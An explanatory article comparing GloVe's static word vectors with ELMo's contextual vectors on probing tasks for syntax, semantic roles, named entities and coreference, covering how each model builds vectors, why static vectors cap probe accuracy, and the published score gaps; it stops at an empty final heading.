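# Static and contextual word vectors on probes of sentence structure: why GloVe trails ELMo

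## GloVe, ELMo and the probes that compare them

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a language-processing program. Training gives similar lists to words with similar uses, so what a program learns about *Tuesday* partly applies to *Thursday*.

A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, so *bank* has the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. A contextual vector represents a single occurrence of a word, and a neural network computes it from the whole sentence. GloVe, which three researchers at Stanford published in 2014, is among the most widely used sets of static vectors. ELMo, which researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington published in 2018, produces contextual vectors.

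GloVe and ELMo are both old by the standards of the field. Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026), in *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, surveyed 149 papers from seven decades and concluded that word vectors have gone from being a research product to a standard component of larger models, typically a fixed lookup table beneath further layers. Current language models therefore contain both kinds of vector, static in the bottom layer and contextual in the layers above it. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, retrained GloVe on newer text, partly because the 2014 vocabulary had no entry for *covid*, and they still recommend static vectors where data or computing power is scarce.

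Soon after ELMo appeared, researchers wanted to know what its vectors contained that older ones lacked. Most of the measurements come from two 2019 papers, *What do you learn from context?* by Tenney, Xia and colleagues, and *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* by Liu, Gardner and colleagues. Both teams trained small classifiers to recover facts about sentence structure from the vectors alone, and in both papers GloVe usually scored lower than ELMo.

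### How GloVe makes a vector

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts by counting how often each word appears near each other word in a very large text. The counts form a matrix X, where Xᵢⱼ is the count for word j near word i. The window covers ten words on each side of word i, and a neighbour d words away adds 1/d to the count.

Dividing a row of the matrix by its total gives the probability of finding each neighbour near word i. Pennington and colleagues noticed that ratios of these probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. In a text of six billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* was about twelve times as likely to occur near *steam* as near *ice*. The ice-to-steam ratio was 1.36 for *water*, which goes with both, and 0.96 for *fashion*, which goes with neither.

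They wanted differences between word vectors to carry these ratios, and that wish leads to a simple requirement for every pair of words:

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, and w̃ⱼ is a separate vector for word j as a neighbour. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The terms bᵢ and b̃ⱼ are single numbers, one per word in each role, that account for how frequent the words are overall. Subtracting the equation for *steam* and *solid* from the equation for *ice* and *solid* gives an equation whose left side contains the difference between the *ice* and *steam* vectors, and whose right side is the logarithm of 8.9 plus a constant that is the same for every neighbour.

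A few hundred numbers per word cannot satisfy billions of such equations exactly. Training therefore looks for the vectors that come closest, by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors over all pairs in the vocabulary:

J = Σᵢ,ⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The weight f(x) equals (x/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair with a count of 1 has about 3 per cent of the weight of a pair with a count of 100, which keeps rare and noisy pairs from dominating. The cap at 1 keeps very frequent pairs from dominating. Pairs that never occur together get no weight, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero and greatly reduces computation, since zeros make up 75 to 95 per cent of the matrix.

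Each word has two vectors, one for each role. Pennington and colleagues add them to get the word's GloVe vector. Both probing studies used the version with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

GloVe learns from context in the sense that its counts come from real sentences. But the matrix adds up the counts from all the sentences in which a word occurs, and GloVe learns the word's vector only from these totals. After training, using GloVe means looking up a row in a table.

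### How ELMo makes a vector

ELMo is an encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector for each word. Peters, Neumann and colleagues built it from three layers (*Deep contextualized word representations*, 2018).

Layer 0 is a network that takes the characters of a single word as input. It applies 2,048 filters that match short runs of letters, then condenses the matches into a shorter vector. It doesn't use the neighbouring words, so its output is a static vector, the same in every sentence. GloVe's vectors are also static, but they are looked up in a table rather than computed from spelling. Because layer 0 uses spelling, it can produce a vector for a word that never occurred in the training text, and even a rare word's vector can reflect an ending such as *-ed* or *-ly*.

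Layers 1 and 2 add information from the rest of the sentence. Each consists of two long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM processes a sequence one word at a time, updating a vector called its state from the new word and the previous state. Learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps. One LSTM in each layer runs from left to right, so its state at a given word depends on that word and everything before it, while the other runs from right to left and covers the word and everything after it. Each produces 512 numbers per word, and ELMo joins the two sets into a vector of 1,024. Layer 2 repeats this process on the output of layer 1, still keeping the two directions separate.

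The training task is to predict words. At each position the left-to-right network must predict the next word from those so far, and the right-to-left network must predict the previous word from those that follow. For a sentence of n words t₁ to tₙ, training maximises

Σₖ [ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, tₙ) ]

where the first term is the left-to-right prediction of word k and the second the right-to-left one. The two directions share the character network and the final prediction step, and each has its own LSTMs. Peters and colleagues ran ten passes over a collection of about 30 million sentences, mostly news. Nobody supplied a parse tree or a grammatical label at any point.

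The trained encoder offers three vectors for each word, h₀, h₁ and h₂, one per layer. Whoever uses ELMo for a task usually blends them:

e = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Training on the task sets these numbers while the rest of ELMo stays frozen. It can put most of the weight on h₀ if the task needs only the word itself, or shift weight to the higher layers if the task depends on the sentence. Tenney and colleagues used this weighted sum, while Liu and colleagues tested each layer separately and reported the best one.

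BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), introduced a few months later, replaces ELMo's LSTMs with 12 or 24 Transformer layers, in which each word's vector draws on the words to its left and right at the same time. It learns to recover a random 15 per cent of the tokens, most of them masked, and to judge whether one passage of text really follows another.

GloVe and ELMo differ in more than their use of context. ELMo's vectors are longer, with 1,024 numbers against GloVe's 300, and they build on spelling. ELMo was also trained on less text. By Liu and colleagues' figures, it learned from 800 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what GloVe used. Because of these differences, Tenney and colleagues also ran their classifier on ELMo's layer 0 alone. Comparing layer 0 with full ELMo isolates the contribution of the sentence much better than comparing GloVe with ELMo does.

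### Probes and the four tasks

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a linguistic label from a frozen encoder's vectors. Liu and colleagues argue that if a simple model can predict a word's part of speech from its vector alone, one can reasonably conclude that the vector encodes the part of speech. But decoding a feature from a vector does not show that the model uses it in its predictions, as Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) point out in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 studies of syntax in Transformer models. In their count for BERT-like models, probing fell from 27 studies in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They suspect that growing awareness of such problems explains the decline.

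Tenney and colleagues named their version edge probing. They split each traditional language-analysis task into separate decisions, each about one span (a run of consecutive words) or a pair of spans. The name comes from graph theory, where these decisions would be labelled edges. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) still uses the format, applying it to newer questions about language-model vectors. Four of the tasks matter most for this comparison.

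Named entity labelling is the task of identifying what kind of thing a name refers to. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the span is *Disney* and the correct label is organization. The same word could name a person in another sentence.

Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", the probe receives the verb *pushed* together with one of its arguments. The correct label is ARG0 (the one who pushes) for *Mary* and ARG1 (the one who gets pushed) for *John*. Numbered roles like these are core roles, while others, such as purpose, cause or negation, are non-core.

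Coreference is the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. In the Disney sentence, *Disney* and *it* do, so the answer is true. Tenney and colleagues took the positive pairs from an annotated corpus and treated all remaining pairs of mentions as negatives. They also added a small, much harder set in which grammar alone doesn't determine the answer. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", a reader has to understand the situation to know that *they* refers to the characters.

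Syntactic arcs come from dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of directed links between words. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Dependency Parsing*, give the example "I prefer the morning flight through Denver". An arc labelled subject runs from *prefer* to *I*, and another labelled direct object runs from *prefer* to *flight*. The word at the start of an arc is the head. In edge probing, the probe receives a word and its head and predicts the label, a task known as arc classification. Liu and colleagues also tested arc prediction, where the probe predicts whether two words are linked at all. For each true pair, they made a false one by replacing the head with another word chosen at random from the sentence, so guessing yields 50 per cent.

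The tasks in Tenney and colleagues' suite differ a good deal in the number of labels and in the amount of training material:

| Task | Input to the probe | Possible labels | Training decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | one span | 18 | 128,000 |
| Semantic roles | verb and argument | 66 | 599,000 |
| Coreference, main set | two mentions | 2 | 248,000 |
| Coreference, hard set | two mentions | 2 | 1,800 |
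| Syntactic arcs | word and its head | 49 | 204,000 |

### Inside the edge-probing classifier

Tenney and colleagues illustrate their classifier with the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream". The task is semantic role labeling, with *eat* as the first span and *strawberry ice cream* as the second. The encoder runs over the whole sentence and produces five vectors, one per word. The probe receives four of them, because *I* lies outside both spans.

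The probe first reduces every vector to 256 dimensions with a learned linear projection, so that vectors from all encoders are the same size in later steps. The verb span and the argument span have separate projections, since different information may be useful in each.

Next, the probe uses attention pooling to turn a span of any length into one vector. It computes a score for each word in the span, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the word vectors. *Eat* is a single word, so its weight is 1. For *strawberry ice cream*, training could put most of the weight on *cream*, the noun that the other words modify.

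The probe then joins the two span vectors and passes them through a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers. An MLP alternates linear steps with a simple nonlinear function, so it can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum would miss. The last step produces one number for each possible label and maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the example, the output for ARG1 should be close to 1 and all the others close to 0. Each label has its own sigmoid, so a high score for one label doesn't force the others down, and the researchers can examine each label separately. Training adjusts only the probe and the few weights that blend ELMo's layers, while the rest of the encoder stays fixed.

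The main point of the design is that the probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. Semantic roles usually depend on the rest of the sentence, which the probe can access only through those vectors. ELMo's vectors may carry information about *I*, but GloVe's cannot, so with GloVe the probe's input for *eat* and *strawberry ice cream* is identical in every sentence where the two spans occur. That input also loses the order of words within each span, because a weighted sum of static vectors is the same in any order.

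Liu and colleagues used a simpler probe, a linear one with no hidden layer. For tasks on word pairs, it receives the two vectors and their entry-by-entry product, and only the product lets it relate the two words to each other. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

### What the scores measure

Tenney and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of the labels assigned by the probe that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the probe assigned. Suppose a test set contains 16 organizations, and a probe applies the organization label ten times and is right eight times. Precision is then 80 per cent, recall is 50 per cent, and F1 is about 62. This is below the ordinary average of 65 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values. The published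 figures pool the decisions for all labels of a task before computing F1, so frequent labels affect them more than rare ones.

Tenney and colleagues included GloVe as the baseline for CoVe, an encoder trained on English–German translation whose vectors contain GloVe vectors. But they used the same classifier and test data for GloVe and ELMo, so the two scores can be compared.

Tenney and colleagues warn that edge probing scores are in general not comparable with those of a complete parser or entity tagger. A complete system starts from raw text and must find the names, arguments or heads before it can label them, and it loses points for each one it misses. Edge probing supplies the correct spans in advance to isolate what the vectors encode. The same caution applies when comparing the two probing studies. Liu and colleagues' entity probe receives one word's vector at a time and has to mark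 where each name begins and continues as well as what kind of name it is, which is harder than labelling a span that is already marked.

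## What one fixed vector per word cannot tell a probe

With static vectors, a probe receives the same input and makes the same prediction whenever the same words fill the spans. If two sentences have the same words in their spans but different correct labels, the probe must get at least one wrong. This limits its accuracy however good the vectors are.

Write x for the words in the spans and y for the correct label. Let p(x) be the share of test decisions with the words x, and p(y | x) the share of those decisions with the correct label y. The probe outputs a single label g(x) every time x occurs, so it is right in a share p(g(x) | x) of those cases. It cannot do better than to output the most frequent label for x. Adding up over all x gives

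accuracy = Σₓ p(x) p(g(x) | x) ≤ Σₓ p(x) maxᵧ p(y | x)

where maxᵧ takes the largest share that any label has. Neither the vectors nor the probe appear on the right-hand side. Longer vectors, more training text or a deeper probe can bring the score closer to the limit, but they can't raise the limit itself.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, give examples in which the name *Washington* refers to a man born into slavery, a team in a four-game series, a city that Blair visits and a government that passes a seatbelt law. Suppose an invented test set contains the name 100 times: 60 times as a place, 25 as an organisation and 15 as a person. GloVe gives *Washington* the same vector each time, so a probe on that vector can do no better than always output "place", which is right 60 per cent of the time.

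Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive a matching result for information:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; W) ≥ I(T; e(W))

T is the label, R the contextual vector, W the word and e(W) its static vector. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first inequality holds if no two occurrences share a contextual vector, because the vector then identifies the word. The second holds because looking up a word's static vector cannot add information about the label. With the invented counts, knowing that the word is *Washington* leaves 1.35 bits of uncertainty about its label, and looking up its GloVe vector does not reduce that uncertainty.

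*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) shows how closely real probes approach the limit. Zhang and Bowman trained MLP probes on the lexical layers of several encoders to predict either parts of speech or supertags, which are detailed labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent label in the training text scored 89.9 per cent on parts of speech and 71.6 per cent on supertags. Probes on trained static vectors scored from 89.6 to 90.6 per cent on parts of speech and from 70.8 to 72.0 per cent on supertags. Random vectors did just as well. Some scores slightly exceed the baseline, which is possible because the baseline takes its labels from the training text, while the true limit depends on the test text.

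Training the vectors helped when labelled examples were scarce. With 1 per cent of the labelled sentences, probes on random vectors reached about 79 per cent on parts of speech, and probes on the best trained vectors reached almost 90. Similar words have similar trained vectors, so a probe needs fewer examples to approach the limit for one fixed vector per word.

### Identical inputs with different labels

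Static vectors limit a probe's accuracy most when the same words occur equally often with opposite labels. In "Mary pushed John", the correct semantic role for the pair (*pushed*, *Mary*) is ARG0, the one who pushes. In "John pushed Mary", the probe receives the same two vectors, but the correct label is ARG1, the one pushed. For (*pushed*, *John*), the labels are reversed. The probe can get only two of these four decisions right.

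F1 is limited for the same reason, but its maximum is different. Each label has its own sigmoid, so an edge probe can assign both ARG0 and ARG1 to *Mary*. If it assigns both labels in all four decisions, precision is 50 per cent and recall is 100 per cent, so F1 is 67.

In arc prediction, a single sentence is enough to create the conflict. "The dog chased the cat" contains *the* twice, and each occurrence depends on the noun that follows it. Pairing both occurrences with both nouns gives four decisions:

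| Occurrence of *the* | Candidate head | Linked? | Words behind the static input |
|---|---|---|---|
| before *dog* | *dog* | yes | *dog*, *the* |
| before *cat* | *dog* | no | *dog*, *the* |
| before *dog* | *cat* | no | *cat*, *the* |
| before *cat* | *cat* | yes | *cat*, *the* |

Each input occurs once with "yes" and once with "no", so the best possible accuracy is 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues' data can contain these four pairs, because the false heads are random words from the same sentence. But the random word could also be *chased*, and a static probe can learn to reject that pair because a verb is rarely the head of *the*.

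Arc classification avoids this conflict, since any arc between *dog* and *the* has the label determiner. But other pairs of words can need different labels in different sentences. Pimentel and colleagues compare "love is blind", where *love* is the subject, with "greed can blind love", where it is the direct object. In Universal Dependencies, a widely used scheme for annotating syntactic arcs, *blind* is the head of *love* in both sentences. A probe on static vectors therefore receives the same input for both arcs, even though their correct labels differ.

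In the earlier coreference example, "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", *they* refers to the characters. If the ending changes to "because they bought tickets", *they* refers to the audiences. The correct answer for (*characters*, *they*) changes from true to false, and for (*audiences*, *they*) from false to true. Both pairs of static vectors stay the same, so a probe again gets only two of the four decisions right.

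### Word order inside a span

The formula for attention pooling shows why a probe on GloVe also loses the order of words within a span. Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, write out the version that Tenney and colleagues used:

αₖ = v · eₖ

aₖ = exp(αₖ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

s = Σₖ aₖ eₖ

Here eₖ is the vector of word k after projection, αₖ is its score, aₖ is its weight, and s is the vector for the span. The scores come from a learned vector v. With static vectors, a word has the same score in any position, so reordering the words changes neither sum.

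Suppose *Paris* has a score of 0 and *Hilton* a score of 1, which gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. "Paris Hilton" is a person and "Hilton Paris" is a hotel, but both spans have the same vector, 0.27 times the vector for *Paris* plus 0.73 times the vector for *Hilton*. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) classes this kind of pooling as permutation-invariant and applies it to sets, where order has no meaning. In the accuracy limit, x therefore stands for the unordered collection of words in each span.

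This loss comes from the probe rather than from GloVe. Tenney and colleagues took the pooling step from the coreference system in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017), which also uses separate vectors for the first and last words of the span. With these, even a static probe could tell the hotel from the person. Toshniwal and colleagues compared attention pooling with methods that use the two end words and found no large differences on named entities, where most spans are short. But they tested only contextual encoders, whose vectors can carry word order through the pooling step, so it remains unclear how much GloVe loses.

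### Why real scores lie far above chance

The examples with a limit of 50 per cent are extreme, because most words in ordinary text strongly favour one label. Suppose *Washington*, with the invented counts above, makes up a tenth of the names in a test set, and every other name always has the same label. The limit for the whole set is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96, or 96 per cent.

Parts of speech show the same effect in real text. Jurafsky and Martin report that about 85 per cent of the distinct words in two English corpora have only one part of speech. The ambiguous words are common enough to make up 55 to 67 per cent of running text, yet choosing each word's most frequent part of speech is correct about nine times in ten.

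People can also usually guess who did what to whom from the words alone, though not in a sentence like "Mary pushed John". Given *chewed*, *bone* and *dog*, for example, they don't need word order to tell that the dog did the chewing. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) showed English speakers the subject, verb and object from real sentences, with the two nouns in random order. The speakers correctly chose the noun that performs the action about 89 per cent of the time. A classifier given static vectors for the same kind of input scored between 82 and 91 per cent on three English corpora.

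Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammatical cues such as word order are necessary in at most 10 to 15 per cent of these clauses. The hard cases include pairs of people, as in "Ray helped Lu", and inanimate subjects that act on living things. Clauses with pronouns are easier, because forms such as *I* and *them* mark the role by themselves. The experiment left pronouns out, but Mahowald and colleagues estimate that including them would raise the share of clauses in which word order is redundant to about 95 per cent. A semantic-role probe has less information than their participants had, because it receives the verb and one argument but not the other noun.

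Longer spans help too, because they include some context. *Washington* is ambiguous, but "Washington Post" is almost certainly an organisation. A phrase that begins with *because* probably gives a cause, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. In the formula, x is all the words in the span, and a longer x usually has a more predictable label.

The limit is too loose to be useful for long spans. A phrase that occurs only once in the test set has only one correct label there, so it adds no unavoidable error, but the probe may still mislabel it because it must generalise from other phrases in its training data. The limit therefore explains errors on short, recurring spans much better than errors on long ones.

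Edge-probing classifiers can also achieve high scores by exploiting accidental correlations in the datasets, as Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) found in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*

### What a contextual vector must carry

To get past the limit, an encoder must give the same word different vectors in different contexts, and the differences must be relevant to the label. The vector for *Washington* must contain information about neighbouring words, such as *arrived in* or *passed*. Ray Choudhury and colleagues give the example "the Met is closing soon", where only the surrounding words show that *Met* is a noun. If a probe can recover this from the vector for *Met* alone, the encoder must have included information from those words in the vector.

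Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, trained probes to recover a property of one word from the vector of another in five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". One probe, for example, used the verb's vector to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. Klafka and Ettinger chose the sentences so that the other words gave no clue to the property. Past-tense verbs, for instance, have the same form after *lawyer* and *lawyers*. As intended, probes on GloVe vectors performed at chance except when given the vector of the target word itself.

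ELMo's vectors strongly encoded the subject's number and animacy at every position in the sentence. The subject's gender was easy to recover from the vectors for the verb, the second *the* and the object, but harder from the subject's own vector. Contextual vectors therefore contain information about other words, though an encoder may spread it unevenly.

A probe can recover the arcs in "the dog chased the cat" only if the two vectors for *the* contain some information about position, such as which noun comes next. If they recorded only that *dog* and *cat* occur somewhere in the sentence, they would still be identical.

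A probe can tell Mary's role in "Mary pushed John" from her role in "John pushed Mary" only if the vector for *Mary* reflects that role, or at least which side of the verb she is on. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) tested which of these BERT's vectors reflect by swapping subjects and objects, so that "The chef chopped the onion" became "The onion chopped the chef". They trained probes on ordinary sentences to tell subjects from objects using only a noun's vector. In BERT's higher layers, the probes classified the nouns accurately in both the original and the swapped sentences.

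A noun's rough position was not enough for the probe to identify an unexpected role. When Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, accuracy fell close to chance on nouns in unexpected roles but stayed high on nouns in their usual roles. An average over ordinary text would mostly hide this failure, because nouns usually appear in the roles their meanings suggest.

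Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found weaker signs of roles in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared the vectors of whole sentences in which either person could plausibly perform the action. If roles mattered most, the vector for "The lawyer saved the author" should be closer to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer" than to the one for "The author saved the lawyer". Instead, sentences with the same grammatical form had more similar vectors. They also found little role information in any subset of the numbers in these vectors, although some attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the others, captured roles reliably. Their main tests used one vector for the whole sentence, while an edge probe reads the vectors of the verb and its argument. A role could therefore be easy to recover from the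 vector for *lawyer* and still have little effect on the vector for the sentence.

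## How far GloVe trails ELMo on each task

GloVe trails ELMo by anything from almost nothing to 36 points out of 100, depending on the task. Tenney and colleagues report F1 for an MLP probe. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, and their ELMo figures are for its best layer, except on coreference, where the figure is for a learned blend of the layers. The scores from the two 2019 studies are as follows, with GloVe's before the arrow, ELMo's after it and the gap (computed before rounding) in brackets:

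| Task | Tenney and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arc classification, web text | 75.0 → 93.9 (18.9) | 72.7 → 93.0 (20.3) |
| Arc classification, Penn Treebank | – | 77.5 → 96.1 (18.6) |
| Arc prediction, Penn Treebank | – | 74.1 → 89.0 (14.9) |
| Semantic arc prediction | – | 68.9 → 87.7 (18.8) |
| Constituents | 56.1 → 84.6 (28.5) | – |
| Semantic roles, all | 59.7 → 90.1 (30.4) | – |
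| Core roles | 56.2 → 92.6 (36.4) | – |
| Non-core roles | 67.7 → 84.1 (16.4) | – |
| Named entities | 88.4 → 95.6 (7.2) | 53.2 → 82.9 (29.6) |
| Coreference, main set | 72.9 → 84.0 (11.1) | 73.0 → 73.2 (0.3) |
| Coreference, hard set | 52.1 → 53.5 (1.4) | – |

In Tenney and colleagues' own table, GloVe's scores stand under CoVe, the translation encoder for which GloVe is the baseline.

Constituents are the phrases of a sentence. The probe classifies each phrase by type, such as noun phrase for "a global brand" and verb phrase for "is a global brand". Semantic arcs link words by meaning rather than by grammar. In "Mary wants to leave", one semantic arc joins *wants* to *Mary* and another joins *leave* to *Mary*, because she would be the one leaving. The Penn Treebank is a collection of parsed newspaper text.

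Tenney and colleagues give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points for the hard coreference set and half a point or less for their other tasks in the table. Sampling error could therefore explain the gap between GloVe and ELMo on the hard coreference set, but not the gaps on those other tasks.

### Syntactic arcs, where the studies agree

Both teams tested arc classification on the English Web Treebank, the closest they came to running the same experiment. The MLP probe scored 75.0 on GloVe and 93.9 on ELMo, a gap of 19 points. The linear probe scored 72.7 and 93.0, a gap of 20 points. The two scales, F1 and accuracy, should be nearly the same here, because F1 equals accuracy when a probe assigns exactly one label to every arc.

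Liu and colleagues' linear probe had far more training data on the Penn Treebank than on the web text. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) lists about 910,000 training arcs for the Penn Treebank and 204,000 for the web text. GloVe and ELMo both score higher on the Penn Treebank, but the gap between them is almost the same.

The gap is smaller on arc prediction, at 14.9 points on the Penn Treebank and 12.5 on web text, even though a static probe can't tell apart the two occurrences of *the* in "The dog chased the cat" on this task. ELMo also does worse on arc prediction, where it removes 58 per cent of GloVe's errors, compared with 83 per cent on arc classification. In addition, the false heads are chosen at random, which leaves GloVe many easy decisions, and its score of 74.1 is nearly halfway from guessing to a perfect score.

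Liu and colleagues also tested how well the vectors predict higher levels of sentence structure. They used the probe to identify the type of phrase that directly contains a word, then the phrase around that phrase, then the next one up. GloVe's score fell from 81.8 to 54.0 to 41.2, and ELMo's from 95.6 to 81.6 to 67.5. The gap doubles from 14 points to 28 at the first step up and then stays about the same. A word on its own is a good clue to the smallest phrase around it, but not to the larger ones. For example, *the* almost always sits directly inside a noun phrase, but that noun phrase could belong to a verb phrase, a prepositional phrase or something else.

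### Semantic roles and phrases

Core roles have the widest gap in either study. GloVe scores lower on them than on non-core roles such as cause or purpose, while ELMo scores higher on core roles. A non-core argument often contains its own clue, such as *because*. A core argument is usually a plain noun phrase or a pronoun, and its role depends on whether it comes before or after the verb and whether the sentence is active or passive. Core roles make up about two thirds of the test decisions, so they dominate the overall score.

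GloVe's 56.2 is not directly comparable to the 82 to 91 per cent that Mahowald and colleagues' classifier reached with static vectors. That classifier could compare both nouns and had only two possible answers, while the edge probe has six core labels. The subject is also not always ARG0. In "the door opened", for example, the door is ARG1, the thing that gets opened.

F1 may also exaggerate GloVe's weakness here. A probe normally assigns a label only if its output for that label exceeds 0.5. Suppose that when a certain verb and noun occur together, the noun is ARG0 in 45 per cent of cases, ARG1 in 40 per cent and ARG2 in 15 per cent. A well-trained probe on static vectors then assigns no label and scores nothing on these cases, although always choosing the most likely label would be right 45 per cent of the time.

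Constituents come next in Tenney and colleagues' results, with GloVe trailing ELMo by 28.5 points. For long phrases, the limit on static vectors is too loose to explain much of this gap. A more likely cause is that attention pooling discards word order. "Sold houses" is a verb phrase, while "houses sold" in "the number of houses sold" is a noun phrase, but with GloVe both spans produce the same vector.

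Two further tasks show how much the answer can depend on words outside the span. In relation classification, the probe receives two nouns and must identify the relation between the things they name. In one of Tenney and colleagues' examples, "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the spans are *burst* and *pressure*, and the answer is cause and effect. The word *caused*, which indicates the relation, lies outside both spans. GloVe scored 51.0 and ELMo 77.8.

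In the other task, Liu and colleagues' probe predicted the role that a preposition marks, such as time for *in* in "in Oct 2007". GloVe scored 40.8 and ELMo 75.4. *In* can also introduce a place, and a static vector doesn't distinguish the two uses. English has few prepositions and uses each of them in many ways, so knowing the word narrows down its use less than it does for most nouns.

Tenney and colleagues' scores average 69.1 for GloVe and 84.4 for ELMo over all ten of their tasks. Liu and colleagues report averages of 59.9 for GloVe and 81.6 for ELMo over ten tasks that each label single words. These averages mean little by themselves, since a different choice of tasks would change them.

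The size of a gap also depends on how far GloVe falls short of 100. On named entities GloVe is only 11.6 points short, so ELMo's 7.2-point lead removes 62 per cent of the shortfall. That is close to the 65 per cent it removes on constituents, where the gap is four times as wide. ELMo removes 83 per cent of the shortfall on core roles, 76 per cent on arc labels, 51 per cent on non-core roles and 41 per cent on the main coreference set. By this measure, ELMo still helps most on grammar-related tasks, but context helps more with named entities than the raw gap suggests.

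Later results for Transformer models are more even. Graichen and colleagues found that 147 probing studies detected syntactic information at comparable rates across all categories of phenomena. But they counted how often studies found this information, and a model can have a lot of it without having much more than a static vector does.

### Names and coreference, where the studies disagree

On named entities, GloVe trails ELMo by 7 points in Tenney and colleagues' test and by 30 in Liu and colleagues'. Tenney and colleagues took names from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, and distinguished 18 types. Liu and colleagues used news reports with four types: person, location, organization and miscellaneous. Fewer types should make the task easier, but Liu and colleagues' probe also has to find the names. GloVe gives *of* the same vector in "Bank of America" and "a glass of water", so the probe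 can't label it as part of a name in the first and an ordinary word in the second.

Repetition helps to explain GloVe's high score on OntoNotes. Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted how many test items also occur in the training data with only one label, so that a probe could answer from memory. For names in OntoNotes the share is 71 per cent. Among the five main tasks, GloVe's scores follow the order of these shares:

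| Task | Test items a probe could memorise (%) | GloVe's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| Arc classification, web text | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Coreference, main set | 36.6 | 72.9 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1 | 59.7 |
| Coreference, hard set | 29.0 | 52.1 |

GloVe seems to do best where the test repeats the training data most. A static vector is enough for the probe to recognise a name from its training data, provided the name always has the same label. Constituents are an exception, as GloVe scores only 56.1 on them even though 45 per cent of the test repeats the training data.

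The studies disagree about whether GloVe trails ELMo on coreference. Tenney and colleagues measured a gap of 11 points, while Liu and colleagues found almost none, with 72.96 for GloVe and 73.24 for ELMo's blend of layers. No single ELMo layer did as well as GloVe. From bottom to top the layers scored 72.9, 71.3 and 68.5, so the scores fell as the vectors took in more context. Higher scores were possible, because the same linear probe reached 81.2 on the 24-layer version of BERT. Liu and colleagues concluded that the encoders of the time captured little transferable information about entities and coreference. The two studies used probes of different depth and false pairs of different difficulty, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

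GloVe's coreference scores in the two studies, 72.9 and 73.0, are almost the same only by coincidence. Half the pairs in Liu and colleagues' test are true, so guessing yields 50 per cent. In Tenney and colleagues' test, 78 per cent of the pairs are false by Ray Choudhury and Kalra's count, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right 78 per cent of the time.

The published figure avoids this problem because it is the F1 for true pairs alone, according to *Edge Probing*, the documentation page for jiant, the software behind the study. A probe that always answered "false" would score 0, and one that always answered "true" would score about 36, with a precision of 22 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. GloVe's 72.9 is about twice that, so the words are quite informative. For example, two mentions of *Obama* usually refer to the same man, and *she* rarely refers to a company. The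 same page corrects several dataset sizes in the paper, including that of the main coreference set, which has about 208,000 training pairs rather than the 248,000 listed.

The hard coreference set contains equal numbers of true and false pairs, so guessing scores about 50. Averaged over five runs, GloVe scored 52.1 and ELMo 53.5. The test set has only 949 pairs by jiant's corrected count, so chance alone can move a score near 50 by about 3 points in either direction, and the result doesn't show which vectors are better. GloVe should score near 50 if the same words occur about equally often with opposite answers. ELMo's score could mean that its vectors lack the information or that 1,800 training decisions are too few for a probe to learn to extract it. The 24-layer BERT averaged 61.4, with some runs in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s.

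### Much smaller gains in complete systems

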